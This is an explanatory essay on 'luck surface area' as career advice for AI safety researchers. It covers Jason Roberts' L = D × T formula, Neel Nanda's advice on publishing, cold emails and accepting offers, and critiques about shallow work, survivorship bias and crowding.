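# "Increase your luck surface area" as career advice for AI safety researchers

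## What "luck surface area" means and where it came from

Luck surface area is a person's exposure to unplanned good opportunities, such as a job offer for an unadvertised post or a message from a stranger who wants to collaborate. The programmer Jason Roberts popularised the phrase in 2010, arguing that this exposure depends on how much a person does and how many people know about it. He had founders of small software companies in mind, but the idea has since become career advice in several other fields, including AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. In AI safety, following the advice means publishing one's work, writing to strangers and accepting unusual offers. Its most prominent advocate in the field is Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The advice also circulates in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find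 and do what helps others most, and through which many people came to AI safety.

### Roberts' argument

The phrase came from TechZing, an informal podcast for programmers on which Roberts and Justin Vincent discussed their own small businesses and other topics. They probably first used it in Vincent and Roberts' *Jasonism* (2010), an August episode that covered "how to increase your luck surface area". Roberts (2010) explained the idea in a blog post the same year, after another blogger, Lance Jones, had picked up the phrase. Roberts said only that he had come up with it during a discussion episode a few months earlier.

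The explanation starts with someone who becomes an expert by putting energy into something they care about. Expertise of any kind is valuable to other people, but they can't use it unless they know it exists, so its value grows with the number who do. Some of the people who find out will act on it. They may want to hire the expert, go into partnership or invest, "or who knows what".

Telling many people about a skill is useful because a programmer can't foresee who will want it, or for what. If the programmer could, it would make sense to ask that person directly, and there would be little reason to tell anyone else.

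Roberts also thinks enthusiasm is valuable apart from the skill it produces, because people like to be excited and catch excitement from one another. On this account, someone visibly absorbed in a project draws in even people who have no use for the expertise. This part of the argument is less well supported, since Roberts gives no example and relies on a general claim about human nature.

From these two thoughts comes the definition. The amount of luck in a person's life is "directly proportional" to the degree to which they do something they are passionate about, combined with the number of people to whom they effectively communicate it. Roberts then writes this as an equation:

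L = D × T

L is luck, D is doing and T is telling. Doing covers the work itself and the expertise it builds. Telling is the number of people reached, but because the definition includes the word "effectively", a reader who scrolled past the announcement without taking it in doesn't add to T. If D and T are the sides of a rectangle, L is its area, which explains the "surface area" in the name. Roberts thought the picture explained the idea better than the algebra did.

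### What the multiplication implies

In his text, Roberts says only that doing and telling are "combined", but his formula multiplies them. This is a stronger claim, and most of the practical advice follows from it.

Because Roberts multiplies doing (D) by telling (T), luck surface area is zero if either is zero. An excellent researcher whose work nobody has heard of has none, and neither does a networker with no work to show. If Roberts had added the two terms, both people would have some. Multiplying also means that the value of increasing one factor depends on the size of the other. Telling one more person adds D to the total, so it is worth more to someone who has done a lot, while one more unit of work adds T, so it is worth more to someone who already has a large audience.

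Roberts treats doing and telling as both free to grow. SKMurphy's *Increase Your Luck Surface Area To Get More Customers*, a post for entrepreneurs, objects that they compete for the same hours. As a made-up example, suppose a person starts from nothing and has 40 hours, each of which produces one unit of doing or one unit of telling. An even split gives a luck surface area of 20 × 20 = 400. Spending 36 hours on doing and 4 on telling gives 36 × 4 = 144, just over a third as much. Spending all 40 on doing gives 40 × 0 = 0.

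The exact split matters little near the middle but a great deal near the edges. A split of 25 hours and 15 gives 375, about 6% below the maximum of 400, whichever activity gets more time. Moving one hour from work to telling raises the total from 144 to 175 at a 36/4 split, but lowers it from 400 to 399 at an even split. So even someone who takes the equation at face value has no reason to aim for an exact ratio, but has a strong reason to avoid neglecting either activity.

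Spending half your time on publicity is the best split if you start from nothing, but the answer can change if you don't. A researcher who arrives with 100 units of finished work that nobody has seen would get 120 × 20 = 2,400 from splitting the 40 hours evenly, and 100 × 40 = 4,000 from spending them all on telling. For someone with a large following and little finished work, the same arithmetic favors doing more work. The reach of an hour of telling doesn't affect the best split. If each hour reached ten people instead of one, every total would be ten times larger and 20/20 would still win for the person starting from nothing. Read this way, the equation is mostly useful for asking which of the two factors is in short supply.

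### What the equation leaves out

Roberts gives no units, so none of these figures measures anything. We can't say what value of D a year of research would have, or whether one person's luck is twice another's. The "directly proportional" claim can't be tested until someone decides how to measure D, T and L, so for now the formula works only as a metaphor.

The formula also leaves out quality, or at least hides it. Roberts' prose is about expertise, which suggests that good work should count for more than bad, but D stands for "doing", and a reader could easily take ten hurried projects to be worth more than one careful one. T also counts everyone equally, whether they have a job to fill or no interest in the subject, although in Roberts' account the luck comes entirely from the people who act. A version closer to the argument would weight each listener by the chance that they will do something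 useful with what they hear, so fifty well-chosen readers might easily count for more than five thousand random ones.

The equation doesn't account for bad luck. L can't fall below zero, so more exposure always looks like an improvement. In practice, a wider audience also means more people who see a mistake and more invitations that take time and lead nowhere. Later writers have tried to fill some of these gaps.

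Roberts also offers no evidence, neither data nor a single worked case. He argues from plausibility, which isn't enough to support his conclusion that "you can directly control the amount of luck you receive". Suppose that one reader in a hundred acts on what they read, independently of the others. A hundred readers will then bring one opportunity on average, but there is a 37% chance that they bring none. With two hundred readers, that chance falls to 13%. The writer has improved the odds, which is well worth doing, but plenty of people who do everything right will still hear nothing back, so silence after a first attempt is weak evidence that the attempt was bad.

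Almost anything a person does can count as D, and this looseness has probably helped the idea spread. In *Make Your Own Luck*, Connor calls it a mental model for entrepreneurs, then applies the same equation to finding a job and to personal investing.

### Older relatives of the idea

Scientists and career counsellors had been saying related things for decades. The neurologist James Austin sorted luck into four kinds in *Chase, Chance, and Creativity*, a 1978 book about chance in medical research. Pmarchive's *Luck and the Entrepreneur*, an essay for startup founders, quotes the scheme at length. Chance I is blind luck, which nobody can influence. Chance II comes to people who keep moving and trying things, because activity "stirs up the pot". Chance III goes to those who know enough to recognise a clue, as Alexander Fleming did when a stray mould killed the bacteria in a culture dish. He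 had seen his own nasal mucus do something similar nine years earlier. Chance IV comes to people whose unusual habits and interests lead them to approach a problem in a way no one else would. Roberts' "doing" covers much of Chance II and III. Roberts adds an audience, someone who spots the opportunity and gets in touch, whereas in Austin's examples the lucky person spots it.

The mathematician Richard Hamming took up the same question in a 1986 talk to scientists, *You and Your Research*, in response to the complaint that great science is all a matter of luck. Hamming said that a prepared person sooner or later finds something important, and that luck only determines which important thing they find. This is a more careful claim than Roberts' about control, since Hamming claims only that preparation makes some good outcome likely.

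The closest idea in career counselling is "planned happenstance", which the researchers Kathleen Mitchell, Al Levin and John Krumboltz introduced in 1999. As NACADA, an association of university advisers, summarises it, students can prepare for chance events in their careers and can even bring them about. The theory emphasises a person's dispositions, and McMaster University's worksheet *planned happenstance and your career* (2023) has people rate themselves on curiosity, persistence, flexibility, optimism and risk-taking. Flexibility and risk-taking have no counterpart in L = D × T, which covers whether opportunities arise but not whether the person takes them up. AI safety's version of the advice includes a good deal about taking them up.

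### AI safety as a place to work

AI safety is a young field that was tiny until recently. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, estimated that only around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022. The field has grown quickly since. Its researchers work at large AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits, and many of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Some researchers run experiments on existing AI models, while others do mathematical or conceptual work on how future systems might behave.

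AI safety researchers also disagree strongly about which approaches will work. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that at least some people will probably think their work is useless, whatever they choose to work on. This makes Roberts' equation harder to apply, because established researchers can disagree completely about whether the same piece of work is valuable.

The qualifications needed for AI safety research depend on the role. 80,000 Hours suggests that strong software engineers apply for some research jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning, while people who want to lead research usually need a doctorate. Theoretical work suits people who are very strong in mathematics. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative subjects in less than a year, but it expects many others to need several years of preparation.

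People from these backgrounds often do a fellowship before getting a job. A fellowship is a programme in which a newcomer carries out a research project over a few months. Fellowships seem to be the default way in for researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes two typical participants, a scientist from another discipline who knows how to do research but has written little code, and an engineer who can code but has done little research. MATS, one of the main programmes, pairs newcomers with established researchers. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and got the impression that many talented juniors were arriving while organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A newcomer is therefore often trying to reach a fairly small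 group of busy people.

The field's publishing habits make that easier than in most sciences. Much of the research appears first, or only, on preprint servers, which host papers without waiting for peer review, or on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post results, arguments and unfinished ideas and reply to each other in the comments. Anyone can open a LessWrong account and submit a post. An engineer with no research job can post a weekend experiment there, in the same format as a paper from a major lab, and may get a reply from a working researcher the same day.

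## The case for publishing, reaching out and saying yes

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which, as he explains in *About Me*, tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that trained neural networks have learned. By 2025, when he was 26, he had no doctorate but had published many papers and mentored about 50 people, seven of whom had gone on to leading AI companies. That year, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast asked him how he had done so much so early in his career. "It's mostly luck", he answered. He had entered a tiny field just before it grew, and people who do that can quickly become some of its most experienced members, even if they aren't unusually good. He also gave himself some credit for taking and creating opportunities.

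At the end of the conversation, the host asked for one piece of advice for listeners to remember. Nanda chose "you can just do things", and said that part of this is "maximising your luck surface area". He meant knowing people, getting involved in many things and sometimes saying yes, so that people bring you offers.

Robert Wiblin, the host, combined these two remarks in the written summary of the episode, which makes luck surface area look like Nanda's explanation of his own success. In the conversation they are more than an hour and a half apart, and the second is advice to other people. The three-part version of the advice (write publicly, contact researchers you admire, accept unusual projects that seem a little scary) also comes from the summary. Nanda recommends all three in the interview, but not as a list.

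### Nanda's examples

Nanda's first example is a month in which he wrote a blog post every day to cure himself of perfectionism. He looked back on it in *Mini Blog Post 27*, a week after finishing. He had planned to spend 15 minutes a day but was spending two or three hours by the end, and he wrote about 67,000 words in total. Before that month, he had put 20 hours into a single 5,000-word post and asked about ten people for comments. The daily posts went roughly seven times faster, taking 40 hours instead of the around 270 they would have taken at his old speed, and readers liked them at least as much.

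He also noticed that many people read his best posts, which he promoted, while the mediocre ones got little attention and did him no harm. If that holds generally, a writer who can't predict which posts will succeed does better by publishing more of them.

Nanda says the month led him to meet his partner of four years and helped him produce the public work that later built up his field. Wiblin writes that the posts themselves helped seed mechanistic interpretability, which seems too strong, since most of them gave life advice on subjects like friendship and setting priorities. More plausibly, Nanda learned to publish quickly that month and then used the skill on interpretability.

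In the second example, Nanda spent three hours recording himself reading and commenting on a well-known interpretability paper, then put the video on YouTube unedited. It has had about 30,000 views, although Wiblin estimates that only hundreds of people work on such questions.

The third is his job. Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he took over, without knowing whether he would be any good at it. Publicity doesn't explain this one very well, because he was already on the team when the vacancy appeared. He accepted the role, a step that Roberts' equation leaves out.

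### Publishing

Employers know little about the strangers who apply to them, and every applicant has a reason to look perfect. In his September 2025 advice to newcomers, Nanda describes hiring in interpretability as an uncertain bet for these reasons, so managers look for evidence that is hard to fake. He thinks referees exaggerate, which makes most references useless unless the manager knows and trusts the person writing. Interviews are a poor way to find out whether someone is productive and conscientious. A finished piece of public research is better evidence of both, and the manager can judge its quality directly.

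As a made-up example, suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are excellent. On their CVs, 19 of the 20 excellent applicants and 64 of the other 80 claim to be excellent. Someone who makes the claim then has a 23% chance of being excellent (19 out of 83), barely better than the 20% chance for an applicant picked at random. But if 10 of the excellent applicants and only 4 of the others have a good public project, someone with a project has a 71% chance of being excellent (10 out of 14).

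If the employer won't hire below 60%, whether anyone gets the job depends on the projects. A commenter on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, used this point to argue that becoming known isn't just a contest for a fixed number of jobs. Employers sometimes leave a post empty because they can't tell which applicants are good, so an applicant who removes that doubt can fill the post without taking it from anyone else. But if the employer would have hired someone anyway, an applicant who gets the job by being better known takes it from another applicant.

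The calculation also assumes that weak applicants find it hard to produce good projects. If AI tools let 20 of the 80 weak applicants produce something equally convincing, the 71% drops to 33%. Nanda similarly points out that showing in an email that you have read someone's paper proves less than it did before language models. Public work is probably still good evidence, especially when the author can explain and defend it.

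Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "kind of a portable credential" that counts as much from an independent researcher as from a student at a famous university, provided that people take the time to see that it is good. A prestigious affiliation mostly helps by getting them to look. He thinks a blog post is a fine start for a beginner. Turning a good post into a preprint takes little extra effort and makes it easier for outsiders to recognise and judge. The next steps up are papers for workshops, the smaller meetings attached to big conferences, and then papers for the conferences themselves.

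Papers don't show whether a researcher can work in a huge codebase that hundreds of colleagues are changing at the same time. Large AI companies need people who can, and a short research project gives little practice at it. Nanda says weak engineering is among the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. For those applicants, a year in a software job may be more useful than another paper.

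Employers outside AI safety have also found that writing brings in candidates. In *How to increase your surface area for luck* (2025), Cate Hall, who writes about how people come to take more initiative, describes hiring for an organisation called Astera. Hall was surprised by how many promising candidates arrived through the blog or mentioned it as a reason for taking a job. Here the employer was the writer, so the blog helped candidates judge the employer. Hall thinks it worked because people who enjoy someone's writing tend to share their values. A researcher's posts should attract the right employer for the same reason.

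An adviser at 80,000 Hours sums this up as "get good, be known", and deliberately puts getting good first. The adviser meets ambitious students who treat a job at an effective altruist organisation as the goal, and tells them to aim instead at becoming very good at something rare and useful, in a way that other people can see. One of the adviser's examples is Thomas Hochman, a think-tank researcher who spent a summer and early autumn phoning state environmental departments to ask how they used flexible permits. Hochman called it "objectively soul-destroying work", but it led to an executive order and a new law. Those results were excellent publicity for him, although nearly all his effort went into the work itself.

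The adviser's second reason for working in public is that it brings criticism early. Someone who shows readers a rough version in the first week is less likely to spend three months going in the wrong direction. Comments from a few knowledgeable people on a private draft would provide most of this benefit, without a large audience or any luck.

Policy work needs a different approach. The adviser warns that people who want to work for politicians or think tanks should be careful what they put online and first earn trust by doing the tasks their employer gives them. They still need to be known, but by a smaller group of people who can vouch for them.

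Effective altruists may be worse than most at the second half of the formula. A contributor to the EA Forum noticed that their LinkedIn profiles are shorter and more modest than those of people with similar status in neighbouring industries. The contributor suggested that effective altruists see self-promotion as a selfish use of time that could go to the cause, and that LinkedIn's boastful corporate style puts them off. The contributor thinks this modesty also hurts other people, because someone in an ordinary career who has never met an effective altruist won't learn from a two-line profile that a job in pandemic prevention exists. One reader replied that they keep their effective altruist affiliations private because an employer who learns that an applicant gives money away might offer a lower salary.

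### Reaching out

Publishing reaches people the author has never heard of, while a cold email goes to one chosen person. Nanda gets more cold emails than he can answer. He looks at each one briefly, and there is a decent chance he will reply if he can do so within a minute, but he is much more selective about those that would take longer. He therefore advises senders to assume that the reader is busy and could stop at any line, and to put the request and the most impressive facts at the top, in as few words as possible.

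Nanda wants people who email him to boast, because it helps him choose between them. To avoid sounding arrogant, they can say that he must get many such emails and they are listing a few facts to help him prioritise. He finds a concrete contribution, such as work on a useful piece of open-source software, more interesting than membership of a well-known lab. A good question can also show competence, especially one he doesn't usually hear.

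He also encourages people to write to less famous researchers. Newcomers tend to pick the most famous person in an area, who is usually the busiest. A researcher who joined the team six months ago has more time and can answer most questions from beginners well. On a research paper, that means writing to the first author, who usually did most of the hands-on work, instead of the senior academic at the end of the list.

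Imagine a software engineer who wants to move into interpretability and has read a paper about detecting when an AI model is lying. The obvious email goes to the head of the research group:

> Dear Professor,
>
> I am a software engineer and have been passionate about AI safety for several years. I have read widely on the subject and greatly admire your group's work. I hope to move into research full time, and I believe my background would let me make a real contribution. I would be honoured if you would consider becoming my mentor. I attach my CV and a longer statement of my interests.

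The professor can't answer this in a minute. It asks for months of help, and nothing in it distinguishes the engineer from anyone else who admires the group. Following Nanda's rules, the engineer would first spend a weekend running the paper's code, and then write to the first author:

> Hi Maya,
>
> **Does your lie detector still work on long conversations?** I ran your code on a smaller model, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65% once the conversations passed 2,000 words. I can't tell whether that's my mistake or something you'd expect. I'm a software engineer, and I fixed a memory bug in the library your paper uses. The link below has a one-page write-up with plots, but even a yes or no would help.

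Maya can reply with one sentence, and she may well want to know why the accuracy fell. If she does, a call about the result is a natural next step, and Nanda says mentoring sometimes grows out of exchanges like this. The second email is better mainly because the engineer did some work before writing it, and in Roberts' terms that doing makes the telling worth more.

A single email is still likely to fail, so several advocates emphasise making many attempts. Hall says that unusually successful people stand out for how many things they try, and that their success rate may be very low at first. Of two people working out what to do with their lives, Hall would bet on the one who meets one or two interesting strangers a day rather than one or two a week.

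Suppose that one meeting in a hundred leads to something important. A person who meets one stranger a week has a 41% chance of at least one such meeting in a year, and a person who meets one a day has a 97% chance. But if each meeting takes an hour, meeting someone every day takes 365 hours a year, or about nine full working weeks. That might be a good use of a year between jobs, but it would take a lot of time away from a researcher's work in the middle of a project. Hall's comparison is about people who are still looking for a direction.

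Hall doesn't think anyone can tell beforehand which meetings will be useful. Hall almost skipped nearly all the meetings that mattered most to Hall's career, out of shyness or lack of time. Hall is recalling successes, and doesn't say how many other meetings looked just as unpromising and turned out not to be useful. Still, the account suggests that a person's feelings before a meeting are a poor guide to its value.

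In the slides for a talk, *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, an 80,000 Hours adviser similarly argues that a conversation has limited upside if you already know how it will be relevant. The adviser also gives a more ordinary reason to talk to people: some organisations hire without advertising. They can only approach candidates they have heard of, perhaps because somebody mentioned a name. The adviser suggests writing to people whose work you wish you had done, complimenting them and asking for a 30-minute call. By Nanda's rules that is a lot to ask of someone famous, so it probably works better with junior people.

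Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, runs workshops on "metastrategy", the skill of looking at an unfamiliar problem and working out what your goals are and how to pursue them. At one workshop, Arnold and a participant discussed which actions had been most valuable in the previous year. Many involved publishing a blog post or going to an event, and then more or less randomly meeting people who gave money or whom they later hired. In *Metastrategy = Cultivating good "luck surface area"?*, Arnold recalls "grudgingly" admitting that luck surface area mattered more than the skill the workshop was meant to teach.

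Arnold later decided that managing luck is one part of metastrategy. Sometimes people know exactly what they need, such as a book that teaches a necessary skill, and should just read it. But Arnold still thinks seeking luck is usually more important, especially for finding plans 10 to 100 times better than the current one. The evidence is a conversation at a workshop, though it comes from someone who had a reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. Arnold also turned the idea into an exercise in which people list where their good luck came from this year, then ask how they could get more from the same sources.

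### Saying yes

Nanda advises people to say yes even to things that seem scary and may not go well, "so long as the downside is pretty low". He had already made this argument in a blog post, *Seek Upside Risk*, about choices that offer a small chance of a massive win and a reasonable chance of a tiny loss.

Suppose someone asks you to help with a project that will take 20 hours. There is a 1 in 20 chance that it leads to something you would gladly have spent 1,000 hours to get, such as a job you love. On average, the project gives you 50 hours' worth of benefit (1,000 ÷ 20) for 20 hours of work, a net gain of 30 hours. But you will most likely spend the 20 hours and get nothing. If you accept ten such offers, you will spend 200 hours, with a 60% chance that none of them leads to anything.

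This is why Nanda thinks people turn down too many of these offers. The downside is definite and immediate, while the benefit is vague and usually doesn't arrive, so each failure feels like proof that saying yes was a mistake. He recommends judging the decision by what you knew when you made it.

The argument depends on the downside being low and on the estimated chance of success. If the same project also had a 1 in 20 chance of doing damage worth 1,000 hours, for instance by ruining your reputation with a future employer, the average result would change from a gain of 30 hours to a loss of 20. If the chance of the big win is below 1 in 50, the project isn't worth 20 hours even with no risk of damage, and few people can tell 1 in 20 from 1 in 50 when an offer arrives. Nanda acknowledges that some choices have large hidden downsides, and that someone who always chases a big win will have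 no free time left.

A reader of the post raised a more technical problem, which is that gamblers who always take the bet with the highest average payoff can go broke. A rule called the Kelly criterion avoids this by maximising the average logarithm of what they have, which gives heavy losses more weight. The two approaches agree when the stakes are small, so someone with 2,000 hours to spend, about a working year, should accept the 20-hour project under either. If the hours required and the prize were both 50 times larger, the offer would be 1,000 hours for a 1 in 20 chance at 50,000. The average payoff would still be positive, but under the Kelly criterion the person should refuse, because 19 times out of 20 they would lose half of what they had. Nanda agreed that literally maximising the average can be a bad idea. He said that in practice he accepts when the average payoff is obviously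 and massively positive, and otherwise thinks harder.

His own entry into AI safety fits the rule. After graduating in 2020, he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street and wasn't sure that safety research was for him. He spent a year on internships at three research groups, reasoning that he could stop if it was terrible. He didn't much enjoy any of them, but he learned that there was useful work to do, and then got an offer to join Anthropic's interpretability team when it had about three people. The year carried little risk partly because a Cambridge mathematics graduate with finance internships could expect to find a good job afterwards. Someone with debts or an expiring visa would have risked much more by doing the same.

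Other people can also bear some of the downside. Nanda describes the worst case of taking over the DeepMind team as leading it badly and stepping down, after which the company would have had to find someone else. That would have been a modest setback for him, but his colleagues would have spent those months with a poor manager.

Nanda also wants to be someone who sometimes says yes, because people then keep bringing him offers. The 80,000 Hours slides advise people to offer to do something specific that would benefit the other person, rather than wait for an invitation. A vague offer such as "Let me know how I can help" leaves a busy person to think of a task.

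Doing the work well after saying yes matters at least as much as saying it. Over Christmas 2021 someone asked Hall to help with unpaid legal research on clinical trials. Hall could have done a mediocre job without anyone objecting, but treated the work as important. Soon Hall had an offer to lead the whole effort, and then a chance to co-found a company.

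## Objections: personality, depth, survivorship and crowding

Both Hall and Nanda had to push themselves to follow this advice, Hall because of shyness and Nanda because of perfectionism. Other people find it even harder, and the formula L = D × T doesn't include how difficult the advice is for a given person.

### Telling costs some people more

In the earlier 40-hour example, one hour produced one unit of telling. Suppose a second person needs two hours per unit, because they rewrite every message five times or need a quiet evening after every meetup. Both people do best by spending 20 hours on work and 20 on telling, but the first gets 20 × 20 = 400 and the second gets 20 × 10 = 200. The second person has half as much luck despite following the advice equally well.

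The second person has no arithmetic reason to cut back on telling, but people tend to do less of what they find unpleasant. If the second person spends only 10 hours on telling, the total drops to 30 × 5 = 150.

This objection applies to networking advice in general. The closest version within effective altruism is a 2022 forum post, *EA is too reliant on personal connections*. It argues that every community has its own norms and style, so people who dislike the style stay away and may conclude that they aren't meant to do the work either. One reader replied that a programme had asked for a reference, preferably from someone the organiser knew. The reader had been rejected twice and couldn't tell whether the reference was the reason.

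Employers have an understandable reason to favor people they know. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a new research team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it is much easier to message someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

Writing avoids part of the problem, because it reaches people without the writer having to face a room full of strangers. If the second person can write as fast as the first, the second person is back to 400. In *You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists*, the blogger Ozy Brennan says that hiring managers at nonprofits linked to effective altruism read LessWrong and the EA Forum, so good work posted there helps an applicant more than going to the right parties. In every such workplace Brennan has dealt with, managers hire whoever they think can do the job, and they often use work trials that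 hide who the applicant is. Brennan makes an exception for some sensitive roles, which managers tend to fill from their own networks because a CV doesn't show whether someone is kind, reliable and sensible.

Writing also exposes the writer. ChinaTalk's *Policy*, a career guide from a newsletter about China and technology, tells nervous beginners that they can start anonymously and attach their name later, and that hardly anyone will notice their first posts. ChinaTalk has 50,000 free subscribers but gets fewer than a dozen substantive replies each time it publishes. This should reassure people who fear attack, but it is discouraging for those who hope their writing will lead to a job offer.

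Brennan thinks that if nobody reads your research posts, you lack the skills for the job and should either improve or give up. This seems too harsh, because a good post can easily go unread by chance, and a beginner may not know whom to send it to. Other people could write well but don't want to. In a Hacker News discussion of Hall's essay, which the site frontpage reproduces, one commenter loves researching subjects in depth but can't find a way to share the results without spoiling the pleasure. Such a person might do best to write one thorough post a year and email it to the few people who need it.

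### Visible work can crowd out slow work

Publicity takes time away from research, but it may do more harm by changing which research people choose. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth described how this could happen, using two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a project. Alice tries to find a way to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even if something has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. She learns why the problem is so hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. He has some toy results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

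In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters for human survival. But his lack of progress is very hard to measure, while anyone can see that he has produced something. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on whatever is easy. Wentworth is writing about funding and careers in general, but the argument applies directly to luck surface area, because Bob has something to tell people about and Alice doesn't.

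In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), written after about ten years of trying to solve these problems, tsvibt says that the most important ones tend to be illegible, meaning that outsiders can't easily recognise or judge work on them. People who choose them therefore get less funding, mentoring and collaboration. Tsvibt advises researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping that an idea is good because it would bring them recognition, and then to look hard for the reason it can't work.

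Both critics assume that most current research misses the point, and many researchers disagree. One reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible, since people should often choose problems they can make progress on. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. In the comments on the other post, tsvibt says that research that makes AI risks legible to outsiders is arguably more important right now than alignment research, because it could help slow AI development.

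Wentworth also understates what Alice had to tell people. She had learned why a well-known problem was hard, and a clear post about that could have saved other newcomers months and shown employers how she thinks.

The equation can be changed to give depth more weight. If luck depended on D³ × T, doubling the work would multiply luck by eight, and the best way to spend 40 hours would be 30 on doing and 10 on telling. That gives 27,000 × 10 = 270,000, compared with 8,000 × 20 = 160,000 for an even split. Even 36 hours of doing and 4 of telling, which did so badly under Roberts' equation, would beat the even split with about 187,000. The cube is an arbitrary choice, and with D² × T, two thirds of the time should go to doing. Nobody knows which version is closest to the truth. Doing and telling can both matter without each deserving half your time, though spending no time on telling gives zero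 in every version.

In *Being visible* (lethain, 2020), Will Larson offers a simpler rule for software engineers who want promotion to senior technical roles. He tells them to find out whether a lack of visibility is likely to hold them back and, if so, to raise their visibility past that point, "but not much further". Visibility fades, but they keep what they learn. In L = D × T, the thousandth reader adds as much as the first. Larson's rule is probably closer to the truth for a promotion, since a few leaders decide it and hearing a name for the tenth time won't change their minds. A newcomer to AI safety doesn't know which organisation will have a vacancy next year, so it is harder for them to tell how much visibility is enough.

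*Luck Surface Area, Revised*, a 2026 essay for startup founders, calls Roberts' formula wrong because it ignores where the doing and telling happen. It proposes L = D × T × g(e) instead, where g(e) stands for how well an environment turns effort into encounters. In a shared office, people run into each other in the kitchen, so g is above 1. At a pitch night, everyone is already pitching, so g is below 1. Because g can't be measured, the new formula is as hard to test as the old one. Still, it suggests a way to protect slow work. If moving to an office full of researchers tripled g, 36 hours of work and 4 of telling would score 432, more than the 400 from 20 hours of each at home.

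Nanda's answer to worries about shallow work is that hype can backfire. He told 80,000 Hours that experienced researchers are good at spotting a paper with no substance and will usually think less of the people who wrote it. Those researchers may later make hiring decisions. He wants key limitations in the abstract, because many people read nothing else. He admits that hype can impress a lot of people and that this is useful. He also spends a lot of time on the tweets announcing his papers, because he thinks 95% of people stop after the first one.

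This deals with overselling, but it doesn't help with the choice of problem, since Bob could describe his toy results honestly. Nanda is less worried than Wentworth about beginners doing easy things. Nanda tells those without a mentor to try unambitious projects, because a researcher can find out within hours whether some code works but may need months to find out whether a project was a good idea. That is a good reason to start with an easy project, but a poor one for still choosing easy projects by the tenth. Nanda also says that more than half of an interpretability project often goes on exploring, before the researcher has a clear hypothesis to test. Someone who feels obliged to post an impressive result every week will be tempted to cut that stage short.

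### Nobody interviews the people it didn't work for

80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda because his career had gone well. Its listeners don't hear from people who wrote a post a day for a month and heard nothing back, so they can't tell how many such people there are.

The survivorship objection applies to nearly all advice from successful people. Jason Cohen points out in *Business Advice Plagued by Survivor Bias* (2009) that people don't read articles by founders who failed three times and never succeeded. Scientific American's *The Perils of "Survivorship Bias"* gives the famous example of Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, who all dropped out of college, but many more dropouts started companies that failed.

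Suppose that 1,000 people try to get into AI safety and 800 of them publish something. If 5% get jobs whether or not they publish, 40 of the 50 who succeed will have published. Someone who interviews only those 50 might conclude that publishing helped, although it made no difference. To find that out, they would also have to count the 760 who published but didn't get jobs and the 190 who did neither.

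A commenter in the Hacker News thread on frontpage made the same point with coins, saying that if 1,024 people each flip a coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads and could write a book about how to do it. Another commenter answered that someone who flips 100 times is more likely to get a long run, tried it on a computer, and got nine heads in a row. The reply is fair, since the chance of ten heads in a row rises from about 0.1% with ten flips to about 4% with a hundred. But 96% of the people who flip a hundred times still fail, and the comparison assumes that every new post or email is a fresh chance, which the advocates need to show.

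Luck also makes it hard for people to learn from their own careers. *Playing in the dark*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, starts with poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is around 5% of the money wagered, and luck far outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. The essay argues that it is even harder to judge whether efforts to make AI go well are working, because humanity gets only one try. Apparent success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how skilled someone is.

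A researcher might change jobs ten times in a career, which is too few to separate good habits from good luck. The essay's remedy is for the field to spread its effort over many different bets, including some that look unpromising. This is close to what advocates of luck surface area tell individuals to do.

In *Luck is not a strategy*, Seth Godin also thinks the advice can withstand the survivorship objection. He compares lucky people who explain their success to a man who smoked and drank heavily and lived to 100. Their habits may have had nothing to do with their success, but he thinks turning up in places where luck might help can still be a sensible tactic.

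Nanda raises much of this himself. He told 80,000 Hours that people should take what he says "with a mountain of salt". He said that he was in the right place at the right time and isn't trying to teach anyone to repeat his luck. He is more confident in his advice about research, because he has supervised about 50 people, and about cold emails, because he receives them.

The point about emails is a strong answer to the survivorship objection. Nanda can compare the messages that fail with those that succeed, at least in his own inbox. A hiring manager who reads every application is in a similar position. Their advice deserves more trust than a successful person's account of their own career, although it is mostly about how to get a reply and offers little help in judging whether the reply will lead anywhere.

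Nanda also warns that people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much of. A keen networker will hear "know people" and arrange more coffees, while someone with three unpublished papers will hear "do good work" and start a fourth. He tries to prevent this by describing the mistakes at both extremes, but listeners still have to know which mistake they are making, which a frank colleague can probably tell them.

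### If everyone does it, nobody stands out

Suppose 100 newcomers each email the same researcher once a week, and the researcher can answer ten emails a week. Each newcomer has a 10% chance of a reply. If they all start sending two emails a week, the researcher still answers ten, so each newcomer writes twice as much for about the same chance of a reply.

There are signs of this in AI safety. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, leaving its admission rate nearly as low as Harvard's. Nanda now tells everyone who emails him for mentoring that he mostly mentors through MATS, so even a clever cold email asking him for mentoring leads to the same application form.

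Larson sees the same problem inside companies. He writes on his blog, lethain, that one engineer's visibility isn't entirely at the expense of others, but that at some point it probably reduces their opportunities, because the people they all want to reach have limited attention. Engineers have more room outside the company, where they can find a subject nobody else is writing about.

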